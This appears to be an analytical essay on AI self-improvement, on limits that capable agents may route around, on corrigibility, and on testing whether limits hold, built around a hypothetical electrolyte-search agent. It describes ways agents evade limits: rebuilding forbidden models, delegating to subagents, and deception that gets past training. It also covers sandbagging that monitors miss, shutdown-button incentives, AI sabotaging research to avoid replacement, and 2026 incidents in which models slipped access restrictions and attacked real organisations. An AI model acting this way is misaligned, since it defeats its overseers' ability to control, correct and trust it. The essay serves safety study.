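AI companies now report using AI for much of their AI development. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

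The companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of AI's contribution to progress, because a few lines based on a good idea can matter more than thousands of routine ones. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents.

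An independent test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave questions from unpublished research to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

This pattern fits the gap Christiano described, since a program can test engineering work, while research often depends on someone's judgment. It somewhat supports Yudkowsky's fear of uneven progress, but not his claim that AI won't help with control at all.

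The effect of a ban would depend almost entirely on its wording. A rule against AI writing code for AI would stop most of Anthropic's current programming. A rule against an AI improving itself without supervision might stop very little of it, because people supervise the work, though they may not do so closely. When a model writes four fifths of the code, reviewers are tempted to approve it without careful checking, like the bored staff Yudkowsky describes, who had to approve a new subject every second.

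### Why an agent would want to improve

Even under supervision, a ban is harder to keep if the agent has a reason to break it. Omohundro (2008) gave the standard argument that almost any AI would have one. An AI can change its own software or hardware. Many changes would harm its goals, but some would help it achieve them for the rest of its existence. These lasting benefits can be huge, so the AI will look hard for such changes, including by studying itself.

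*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats the argument and warns that an AI that wants to change itself won't necessarily want the changes that people would like.

The words "last forever" matter a great deal for a task with an end. Suppose an improvement costs $c$ GPU-hours and makes each remaining hour $g$ times as productive. With a budget of $B$ hours, the improvement is worthwhile if

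$$g\,(B-c) > B.$$

The conductivity predictor requires 3,100 GPU-hours. To break even with the full 10,000 available, it has to make the remaining hours about 1.45 times as productive, ignoring what the agent learns from the simulations themselves. If only 4,000 hours are left, it has to make them 4.4 times as productive. An improvement of 1% that required the same 3,100 GPU-hours would break even only after 313,100 GPU-hours in total, so the electrolyte agent would reject it, although an agent with no limit on GPU-hours would accept it.

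A resource cap therefore removes the reason for slow, resource-intensive self-improvement, but not for early improvements that use few resources. A better search routine that takes 50 GPU-hours to develop is worthwhile if it makes the agent half a percent more productive.

*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft philosophy paper, challenges the claim that almost any goal would lead to self-improvement. It concludes that if an agent's desires were picked at random, we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent would choose to enhance its own mind. The paper does find some more limited ways in which rationality biases such an agent's choices. This is a fair objection to a claim about all possible goals, but the battery company didn't pick its goal at random, and better thinking obviously helps with ranking 85,500 mixtures on a fixed budget.

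### Whether an agent would fear its successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that self-improvement would be useful to an AI but thinks the AI would often have a stronger reason to avoid it. People have reason to worry about building something smarter than themselves with goals they can't verify, and Salib argues that an AI does too. He uses words such as "fear" to describe how such a system would act, whether or not it feels anything.

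Even if an AI could give its successor a copy of its own goal, the two might compete. Suppose the goal gives an AI credit only for the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with the same goal would get credit only for its own paperclips, so the first AI would have built a stronger competitor. Salib thinks most goals will refer to the agent in this way, because a system learns much more from a training signal that rewards its own actions.

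The two systems could share a single goal instead, or the first AI could retrain itself. Salib objects that training may give a system a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. He cites an AI that learned to open chests, each of which needed a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

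A paperclip AI might similarly come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the original reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and stop bending metal. The first AI couldn't prevent this by copying its real goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread over billions of parameters that it doesn't understand, so it would face much the same alignment problem that people do.

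Whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib expects it to recognize the risk first, since ordinary people can follow the argument and few can advance AI research. He thinks alignment is the hardest, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable one with the right goal. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

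The argument is persuasive about training a successor, but much less so about the other rows in the table. A conductivity predictor has no goals that could conflict with the agent's, and faster chips and better notes also carry little risk. Salib replies that a large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities, and that building chips would take enough activity in the real world for people to notice. That reply doesn't apply to a better search routine, and many small improvements could together make an agent much more capable.

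The fear also depends on how well the agent expects to do without a successor. Suppose a successor with the right goal would find the electrolyte with probability 0.95, and one with the wrong goal never would. If $p$ is the chance that the goal survives and $s$ is the agent's own chance of success, it trains the successor when

$$0.95\,p > s.$$

Salib's reason for an agent not to improve itself is weaker for harder tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success would want to be 84% sure that its goal would survive self-improvement, while an agent with a 20% chance would accept being just over 20% sure.

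Rewarding honest reports of failure, as the electrolyte agent's goal does, discourages the agent from gambling on a successor more than any general fear of stronger AI would. If reporting failure is worth 0.9, the struggling agent can expect $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$ without a successor. A successor with the right goal is worth $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.995$, so the agent would now have to be at least 92% sure that its goal would survive.

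The coding experiments expose another weakness in Salib's argument. The models in *Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrote their own programs because the system prompted them to, and an outside process kept the results. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should fear an improved AI, but a model can explain a risk when asked and still complete a coding task that adds to it. He excludes tools that don't model their own goals from his argument, and acknowledges that an AI could improve itself by accident before recognizing the risk. The 2026 figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that companies can get a great deal of AI development from their models even if the models don't have self-improvement as a goal.

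Salib also considers whether AIs that feared improvement would stop people from building stronger ones. They could do this by adding bugs to researchers' code or corrupting their data, and he suggests that this might save humanity from itself. But a designer could hardly rely on such an agent, because an AI that sabotages research to avoid being replaced has already escaped its limits, whether or not it modifies its own weights.

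### Proposed rules

Since an agent's own caution is unreliable, some people want governments or developers to forbid self-improvement. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists including Bengio met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a statement on red lines. Under one of these, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.

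The phrase "be able to" makes this rule stricter than it first seems. A general model with access to a computing cluster can train another network even if nobody has asked it to, so its developer would have to remove the ability or block its use. The condition about human approval makes the rule much looser, because a company that approves each change can let AI do nearly all the work. The conductivity predictor is far less capable than the agent, and a chemist could approve it anyway.

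*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues for preventing superintelligence for 20 years, proposes banning AIs that improve other AIs at machine speed. This rule doesn't depend on whether an AI is changing itself, so it avoids the distinction Christiano rejected. It also covers the research automation Drexler had in mind. But the rule is so broad that, read literally, it might forbid the electrolyte agent from tuning its small predictor, and a regulator would have to write an exception for networks that estimate one physical quantity.

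Existing laws mostly require developers to assess the risk of self-improvement. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists models copying themselves or training other models among the possible dangers of the most capable general systems. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This requirement would cover many of the dangers of using a model to build its successor, but the law doesn't prohibit the practice.

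The battery company can write a more precise rule because it has only one agent to govern. It can keep the agent's weights, its surrounding program and the software that scores its results in files that the agent can't change. The agent may record measurements and remarks about mixtures, but not instructions to itself on how to build better tools. To request a new tool, it submits the code and a description of the tool's inputs and outputs. A chemist could test the conductivity predictor on 100 simulated mixtures that the agent had left out when training it. The computing for this test would count towards the 10,000 GPU-hours.

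If the agent later asks to let the predictor choose the next mixtures and book the test benches, the chemist should treat that as a new request, because the predictor would then be doing the agent's job instead of estimating one number for it.

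## Whether capable problem-solving gets around the limits

If a chemist refuses to let the conductivity predictor book test benches, the electrolyte agent may look elsewhere for the help the predictor would have given. Some AI safety researchers think this problem is general, and that a system that can solve hard enough problems will tend to get around limits on what it may know, think about or use.

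1. Hard tasks require a general search for plans.
2. Greater ability and more resources help almost everywhere in that search.
3. A limit blocks particular routes to ability and resources, but it leaves the reason for seeking them in place.
4. The search therefore goes on to the next route that is still open.

A leak occurs when a system acquires, by another route, an ability or behavior that its designers set a limit to prevent.

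### Four kinds of leak

A system can rebuild a forbidden model under another name, as in Yudkowsky's basement puzzle. Suppose an agent is forbidden to estimate a quantity $x$ but allowed to estimate $a$ and $b$, and $x$ always equals $a - b$. Any plan that uses both estimates can depend on $x$ even if it doesn't include $x$ explicitly.

A system can also replace a forbidden ability with a permitted one, much as people who were slow at arithmetic built calculators. An agent that may multiply but not divide can find 91 ÷ 7 by multiplying 7 by 1, 2, 3 and so on until it gets 91.

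An agent can also exceed a planning limit by handing work to subagents. If an agent limited to 100 planning steps starts ten programs that each plan for 100 steps, the total is 1,100 steps unless the limit also counts the programs' steps.

A system can relearn a subject from the task itself. A program that has never seen the rules of chess could work out most of them from records of a few hundred games.

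Rebuilding and relearning can happen in a system that isn't trying to get around its limits. Training for accurate prediction favors whatever improves the predictions, and knowledge of a forbidden subject often does. Substitution and delegation usually start when a plan lacks something, and the agent may handle the gap as it would a broken instrument. A designer who finds that an agent has gotten past a limit therefore can't conclude that it was working against her.

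### Ten tries and 500 tries

The argument is most worrying when there are many routes. If each untried route works with probability $p$, and the agent tries $n$ of them independently, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$, the agent has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 99.3% chance in 500. If the designer makes every route ten times less likely to work, the agent still has a 39% chance in 500 tries. To hold that chance to 1%, she would have to reduce $p$ to about one in 50,000.

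Most importantly, this calculation assumes that the agent is searching for a way around the limits. If it isn't, the 500 tries don't happen, and the designer only has to worry about accidental leaks.

It also assumes that the routes fail independently. Suppose all 500 need a network card that a technician was supposed to remove, and there is a 1% chance that he removed the wrong one. The agent's chance of success is then at most 1%, however many routes it tries.

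A third assumption is that nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose the operators notice one failed try in 20 and switch the agent off when they do. Each try succeeds with probability 0.01 and gets the agent caught with probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. The agent's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%, even if it never runs out of routes to try. Monitoring protects less as the agent gets better at judging routes in advance, because there will be fewer failed tries to notice.

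### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held a series of online conversations, moderated by Nate Soares, about why AI might be hard to control. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, asked why people couldn't train a strong search process to have blind spots.

Yudkowsky compared the idea to building an AI that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Designers might be able to train the AI to refuse to drive a blue car, but it will still have the ability. In his older example of cars and planes, designers could withhold facts specific to planes, but driving a blue car requires no facts beyond those needed to drive a red one.

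He also gave a reason to expect this from training. A difficult problem contains many subproblems, and training usually produces a set of patterns that works across all of them before it produces a separate solution for each. Those patterns then also work on problems outside the training. For example, the human brain has a region for vision but none for designing cars, yet people can design cars. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler design than Yudkowsky had once assumed such a system would need, and it was more general than he had predicted.

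Yudkowsky limited this claim to what happens by default. He agreed that a driver of red cars that couldn't drive blue ones was possible in principle. He also considered an AI that was good only at designing microscopic machines and wasn't superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. His answer to whether anyone could build one was "Perhaps, but not by default," and he added that he didn't know how.

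*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) goes further and argues that general intelligence is all or nothing. A system without it has a large but fixed stock of methods, so if designers delete its method for deceiving people, that method stays deleted. A generally intelligent system can invent new methods, including a replacement for the deleted one. If the designers remove that ability, the system is no longer much use on new problems.

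Ruthenis compares this to Turing completeness, a computer's ability to run any program given enough time and memory. A machine that falls even slightly short of it can't run every program. He concludes that there is no safe field in which to specialize a general intelligence. Even in pure mathematics, founding a new branch means mastering objects that behave unlike any earlier ones, and he thinks a system able to do that could also invent deception.

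A commenter used the comparison with Turing completeness to argue against him. Some extremely simple systems are Turing complete. If the threshold for general intelligence is just as low, AI systems may have crossed it long ago, and researchers can learn about limits by experimenting on existing systems. The commenter added that logic, planning, strategic games and language had each seemed to require general intelligence until engineers achieved them separately.

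Ruthenis replied that if human thought had no real generality, people should come across animals whose successes they can't understand, and they never do. This is decent evidence that human thought is very broad, but not that an electrolyte search needs the same breadth.

### Narrow successes

History gives some support to the optimists. Ngo, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), points out that systems far less general than people had thought necessary succeeded at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding. He expected this to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

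Ngo also doubted that general intelligence arrives in one step. Human brains are very similar to those of chimpanzees, and the two species separated fairly recently, so there probably wasn't time for a new basic algorithm to evolve. He attributed most of the difference to a range of small adaptations and to culture. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so he didn't expect culture to give later systems a sudden jump.

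Later experience supports Ngo only in part. AlphaFold has stayed narrow, but in programming, general models have outcompeted narrow ones. The models that now write most of Anthropic's code can also explain employment law.

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky warned that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily they can be separated. Ngo answered that ignorance can also produce the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear.

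They came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC Conjecture in number theory, by memorizing an enormous number of shallow patterns and searching deeply. He wasn't sure this would work. Science looked harder to him because people have to judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular consequences.

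The electrolyte agent's work involves all three. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI that only analyzes data it did not help collect might be less dangerous than one that experiments. The company could make its agent more like the first kind by having the chemists choose the samples.

His standing objection to such systems was that none could do anything large enough to protect the world from other AIs. He said he could build "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

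### Whether extra ability is worth having

Even in a general search, exploring a forbidden subject may not help with the task. To measure this for an AI that designs microscopic machines, Ngo suggested comparing the extra reward it gets from starting to model people with the extra reward it gets from becoming a better engineer.

Suppose the electrolyte agent's first 1,000 GPU-hours of chemistry raise its chance of success by 0.10, the next 1,000 raise it by 0.05, and each further 1,000 adds half as much as the one before. Learning how to influence the staff would also take 1,000 GPU-hours and would add 0.02. Chemistry is the better use of the first 3,000 GPU-hours, which add 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The next 1,000 would add only 0.0125, less than the agent would gain by studying the staff. A cap of 3,000 GPU-hours would therefore have kept it on chemistry. Under the actual cap of 10,000, the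 agent has an incentive to study the staff for the last 7,000 GPU-hours, and the exclusion of minds has to hold despite that incentive.

Yudkowsky replied that this measure can miss how an ability arises. Evolution rewarded people for skills such as chipping flint tools and outwitting rivals, and the abilities that came with them turned out to be enough to build nuclear power stations, which evolution never rewarded. An AI rewarded for engineering could likewise learn to model people without ever being directly rewarded for it.

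Ngo thought humans were a special case. Genes can hold only a little knowledge, so each person has to relearn nearly everything, and evolution had to make people good at learning in general. A neural network keeps what it has learned from one stage of training to the next, so training puts less pressure on it to become a good general learner. Yudkowsky accepted this account of humans but didn't think it meant AI trained on hard problems would be safe.

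In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler disputes the premise more directly, holding that some goals don't give an agent the usual reasons to gain power, and that strong optimization for a bounded task can itself restrict what a system can do. This fits his distillation proposal, which rewrites a system to be as small as possible, removing whatever its tasks don't use.

However, optimization removes only useless abilities. In the example, influencing the staff is worth 0.02, so a process that selects agents for finding electrolytes would keep that ability or even strengthen it. The company first has to make influence worthless, for instance by settling every request for instrument time before the search begins. Drexler claims only that his measures "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling AGI.

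### A benefit that the limit doesn't remove

Some limits don't change what is useful to the agent. *Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) centers on this point and describes an AI trained to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving its developers. Soares argues that the AI's reason to deceive comes from a fact about the world rather than from a deceptive trait. If deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goals, the training hasn't changed that.

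A capable AI is very good at finding and using helpful facts. It has general habits of thought, such as investigating an unexplained obstacle or looking at a problem from another angle. Each habit is useful and harmless on its own, so the developers have no reason to train against it. But a new combination of these habits may give the AI the benefits of deception without any single thought that it was trained to avoid. The developers can't prevent this by training away the habits, because an AI without them would be bad at solving hard problems.

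For the same reason, Soares thinks early success proves little. A young system may be able to get the benefits of deception only through openly deceptive thoughts, which are easy to train away. Once it has learned enough general methods, it can get those benefits without such thoughts. Even if it learned the methods gradually, over thousands of harmless problems, the first dangerous combination of them can come suddenly.

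Soares illustrates this with a story, which he calls fanciful and unlikely. In comments on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the AI in the story gets past its training by such an elaborate path rather than a far more mundane one. Soares thought the question was fair. He answers objections about the details by arguing that an AI's thoughts must have some organization, and any organization good enough to solve the problem will have weak points of its own. That is plausible, but it does not show how hard those weak points are to reach, which a designer would need to know.

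Xu also pointed out that people who hope to train honest AI mostly want it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just to penalize deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think penalizing deception would be enough. He expected training for faithful reports to run into a similar problem, because an AI can understand its own workings well and still not care about reporting them.

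One of the two solutions he names is to ensure that the AI has nothing to gain from deceiving its operators, so that however hard it thinks about doing so, it correctly concludes that deception wouldn't help. A resource cap written into the goal works this way. If the goal is to get the best result from 200 samples, a 201st adds nothing, so the third premise of the general argument fails for samples. The premise still holds if only a locked cabinet enforces the limit.

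Most of the other restrictions don't remove the benefit of what they forbid. Knowing more about the manager would still help an agent that is forbidden to model her, and a better algorithm would still help one that is forbidden to improve itself. These restrictions need either a goal that the extra ability wouldn't help achieve or Soares's other solution, which is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in the dangerous way.

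He thinks that second course would require a deep understanding of the AI's mind. The developers would probably need to approve the subjects it thinks about. They would also need an alarm for any new combination of ideas that suddenly raises the AI's predicted chance of success, and a large, competent staff to review what the alarm finds. The electrolyte agent could have a simple version of this alarm. If its estimate jumped from 0.80 to 0.95 overnight, the chemists could pause the work and find out why. The reason might be an excellent new solvent, so the alarm would sometimes delay the discoveries the company is paying for.

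### Limits that are good enough

None of this shows that a limit has to be perfect, and Yudkowsky said as much about his exclusion puzzles. In the dialogue with Ngo, he predicted that the first workable method of controlling AI would consist mostly of limits. About 98% of it would be keeping the AI from thinking about unneeded topics close to dangerous inventions, and 2% would be having it think about one dangerous topic without finding a lethal strategy in it.

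Ngo imagined an AI that reasons well for a few hours but loses track of its plans within a week, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky said a cap on how far back a system can look was one of the obvious precautions. He said developers should start with a low cap, raise it slowly and stop at the lowest setting that solves the problem.

He then described how the cap might fail. Earlier events may leave traces in what the system can still see. A system may also do more than it was trained to do. He gave the example of Transformer-XL, a 2019 language model that was trained with a window of roughly 380 tokens but could handle about 4,000. Even so, he thought developers could "maybe get away with" such a cap some of the time, depending on how much superintelligence they were using elsewhere.

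This concession is about degree, and the disagreement is partly about degree too. Ngo asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. For the electrolyte agent, 1% would be 100 GPU-hours, which may be plenty for planning how to win over one manager. The share of effort matters less than whether the agent ever finishes such a plan and acts on it.

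*bounded ai might be viable* calls the range of abilities it aims for a "Goldilocks Zone". One of its examples, a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs, is close to the battery company's agent. The assistant needs to understand the literature, design experiments and correct faults, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere.

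The post's evidence that an AI can be strong in one ability and weak in another dates from early 2025. OpenAI's o1, for example, answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe. Newer models have replaced it, and unplanned gaps in ability may close without warning, so a designer needs a gap she can create deliberately and maintain.

The post also distinguishes a model from the whole system around it. Tools can extend what a model can do, and monitoring can restrict it, but only if the model is too weak in the relevant respects to defeat the monitor. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies on the same distinction in its plan to combine limited components, none of them close to AGI on its own. The general search in such a design takes place between the components, so people have to watch what the components pass to one another.

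Christiano, who had doubts about the behaviorist genie, found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could control only as long as it didn't think about people. If he is right, most agents will never start the 500 tries, and accidental leaks will seldom do much harm. A search for ways round the limits would then show that something else had already gone badly wrong. Soares would answer that an agent may begin the search just to solve the problem in front of it, without rebelling. Both could be right about different systems, because ordinary problem-solving is more likely to run into a limit when the task is hard and the limit is in the way.

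### An agent that favors its own limits

Ruthenis describes one way to keep a general intelligence limited when it keeps trying to rebuild an ability that was removed. A second general intelligence watches the first, and its only purpose is to delete the forbidden ability whenever it reappears. The system then stays limited, although both intelligences are fully general. But this requires trusting the second intelligence, which is as capable as the first.

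The alternative is an agent that supports its own limits. This is part of what alignment researchers call corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct, restrict or shut down the system. Arbital treats limitation as one part of the "hard problem" of corrigibility. The idea is that almost any agent that builds another agent, and suspects it has made mistakes in the design, will want to build in some limits as a precaution. If the electrolyte agent writes a program to sort mixtures, it has good reason to cap the program's GPU-hours in case of a bug. A corrigible agent would apply the same reasoning to itself, because its own designers may have made mistakes.

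This would lead the agent to report any gaps it noticed in its restrictions, and a more capable agent would find more of them. The agent would also build the same limits into any program it created. Soares notes that a system trained only to avoid deceptive thoughts might not copy its restrictions into a successor, because leaving them out isn't itself deceptive. He suggests studying how to make an AI want to pass its limits on.

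Yudkowsky regards corrigibility as "unnatural" for an agent that is good at reaching goals, and a shutdown button shows why. Suppose the electrolyte agent puts its chance of success at 0.80 if it keeps running. The agent gains by preventing people from pressing the button if it values shutdown at less than 0.80, and by getting them to press it if it values shutdown at more. The designer could set the value at exactly 0.80, but then the agent has no reason to keep the button working, and the correct value changes with every test result.

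Stuart Russell proposes making the agent uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a correction as information. Yudkowsky objects that once the agent has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from another correction and has no further reason to defer. The limit of 200 samples could fail in the same way. An agent that respects the limit only because the company may know something it doesn't will stop doing so once it is sure that the company knows nothing more.

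Ngo was more hopeful about training. He saw no reason why a mind should take up "maximize paperclips" as a goal more readily than "obey". If people trained an agent on a lot of data that rewarded obedience, he expected its drive to obey to be about as strong as the human instinct for survival. People sometimes override that instinct, but he thought a drive that strong would be a pretty good starting point.

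Yudkowsky replied that training an agent hard for one thing tends to make it pursue something merely correlated with that thing. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but very few people make that their explicit aim. Similarly, training for obedience might produce an agent that wants high ratings. He also thought obedience was harder to instill than a simple goal about the world, partly because getting good results in complicated situations takes so many rules. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the exchange, commented that people have a good reason to prefer agents that follow rules, even if they are less competent, because they are easier to predict and therefore easier to trust.

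The battery company can accept that loss of competence. It needs an agent that wants to stay within this assignment and treats a gap in its limits as a fault to report, but the agent doesn't have to defer to people on everything. A trained habit of avoiding certain thoughts isn't enough to produce such an agent. As a reviewer of Soares's essay pointed out, an agent that finds something interfering with its work may treat the interference as an error and learn to correct it.

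Suppose the technician miscounts and leaves 203 vials in the cabinet. An agent held back only by the lock has three more samples to use. An agent that favors the limit stops at 200 and tells the technician about the mistake. The chemists would see the same behavior from both agents until somebody miscounted.

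## Testing whether the limits hold

A tester can arrange the miscount by leaving 203 vials in the cabinet, then watch whether the electrolyte agent stops at 200. The trial is easy to run, but it settles only one of the three questions the company must answer before it can call the agent finished.

| Question | Test | What counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the forbidden ability absent? | Ability test: ask for the ability and give the agent every help in showing it | It succeeds, even once |
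| Is the ability present but unused? | Observation test: give the agent ordinary work in which it could use the ability, and watch | It uses the ability unasked |
| Does the agent stay within its scope when leaving would help? | Temptation test: leave open a forbidden route to a better result | It takes the route |

An agent can do well on one test and badly on another. An agent that can't write a persuasive message might still take vial 201, and one that is very good at persuasion might work for 60 days without trying to persuade anyone.

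### Looking for an ability

Suppose the testers want to know whether the agent can manipulate the laboratory manager. They ask it for the messages most likely to make her release another sample, and try them on people playing her part. If the messages work no better than a plain request, the testers haven't found the ability, but the agent may still have it. It may have misunderstood the job, lacked an example to follow or run out of time. And if it succeeds in one try out of 200 on average, testers who make 20 tries will see no successes about nine times in ten.

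In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrongly predicted that no model released that year would break into a simulated company network it had spent five months building. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so a test that stopped after five hours would have recorded all 12 as failures.

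AISI describes its results as a minimum, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve them. Successes need checking too, because a mistake in setting up the network gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap on computing changes the measured ability of agents and how fast the field seems to be advancing. An ability test for the electrolyte agent should therefore allow at least the 10,000 GPU-hours available in the real assignment.

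To keep poor prompting from hiding what an agent can do, testers can explain the task in several ways, show worked examples, supply tools and let the agent see its earlier mistakes. These steps don't help much if the agent has learned to refuse such tasks or to do badly at them on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it.

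Retraining a copy of the agent is the stronger method. The testers reward the copy for persuasive messages, or train it on examples of them, so that it no longer has a reason to underperform. But enough training will teach almost any model almost anything, so the testers also need a comparison model of similar size that is known to lack the ability. If the agent's copy becomes persuasive after 200 examples and the comparison model needs 20,000, the agent already had most of the ability. If both need 20,000, it probably didn't. Experiments on filtered and "unlearned" models followed the same reasoning, measuring how much text it took to restore a missing subject.

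### Watching ordinary work

Once testers have found an ability, they can check whether the agent uses it without prompting. OpenAI did this for Codex, its coding agent, using 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor graded any misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 3 meant something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

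Astra received 34 flags at level 3, about six per 10,000 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither model reached level 4. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper broader permissions than the job required. If an electrolyte agent gave a mixture-sorting program broader permissions than it needed, the agent would have created a subagent outside its own limits.

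The drop from 73 to 34 may partly reflect weaker detection. OpenAI judged misconduct by reading the models' written reasoning, and in other tests it found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra also showed signs of recognizing the exercise as a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This second problem looks less serious because the gap in misconduct was slightly wider among tasks where neither model showed such signs, though a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

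Ordinary work also gives an agent few reasons to misbehave. If the chemists grant every reasonable request, the observation test can't show what the agent would do after a refusal.

### How many clean runs are enough

A temptation test can show restraint only if the forbidden route is open, the agent notices it, and taking it would help with the task. For example, if an agent leaves three vials behind but never counted how many there were, leaving them doesn't show that it held back.

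Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the open Internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization. That is about one in 47,000 runs, but the models could get out only because of a fault in an outside firm's test environment. The useful figure would be the incident rate among runs where the model had a way out, which could be far higher.

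Suppose the battery company carries out 300 proper temptation runs, all independent, and sees no violation. If the agent's true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If an agent completes 300 test runs without violating its limits, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 1%. An agent with a 1% violation rate would pass all 300 runs about once in 20 tries, and an agent with a higher rate would pass less often. At a rate of 1%, an agent would commit about 100 violations in 10,000 assignments.

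When the number of clean runs $n$ is large, the bound is close to $3/n$, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A company developing a single battery may accept a 1% bound if the worst violation is an extra vial, but a supplier that plans to sell the agent to 10,000 laboratories shouldn't.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the testers write ten scenarios and run each 30 times. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they have ten results instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26%. The calculation also assumes that future assignments will resemble the tests, so it doesn't cover temptations that nobody thought of.

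The company can't run every test at full length, because three hundred runs of 60 days would take 49 years on one set of benches and use up 60,000 samples. It has to shorten or simulate most of the runs, and then consider whether the agent can tell the difference.

### What agents did in 2026

Several incidents during 2026 began as tests of something else. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on an internal Slack channel, although the contest's instructions asked for a public submission. The model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and then submitted its results publicly. In another case,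 the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed this behavior, so the company paused access and wrote new tests based on what had happened. It also found that its models retained their instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them within bounds for longer. This matters for an electrolyte agent that is given its limits on day 1 and has the most reason to exceed them on day 59.

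OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with new monitoring, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. The model may not have attempted the same things in the replay, so this is only a rough measure of the improvement. The company had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

AISI also had an incident during a hacking exercise. It gave agents live Internet access and switched off the filters that normally block attacks, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. In 19 cases, the agents acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. OpenAI said two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the 19. The instructions had named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope,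 but AISI had meant everything beyond the simulated networks to be off limits.

Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing filters. Those conditions explain why the attacks were possible, but not why agents with a simulated target turned to real ones. AISI said it had never instructed them to deceive anyone.

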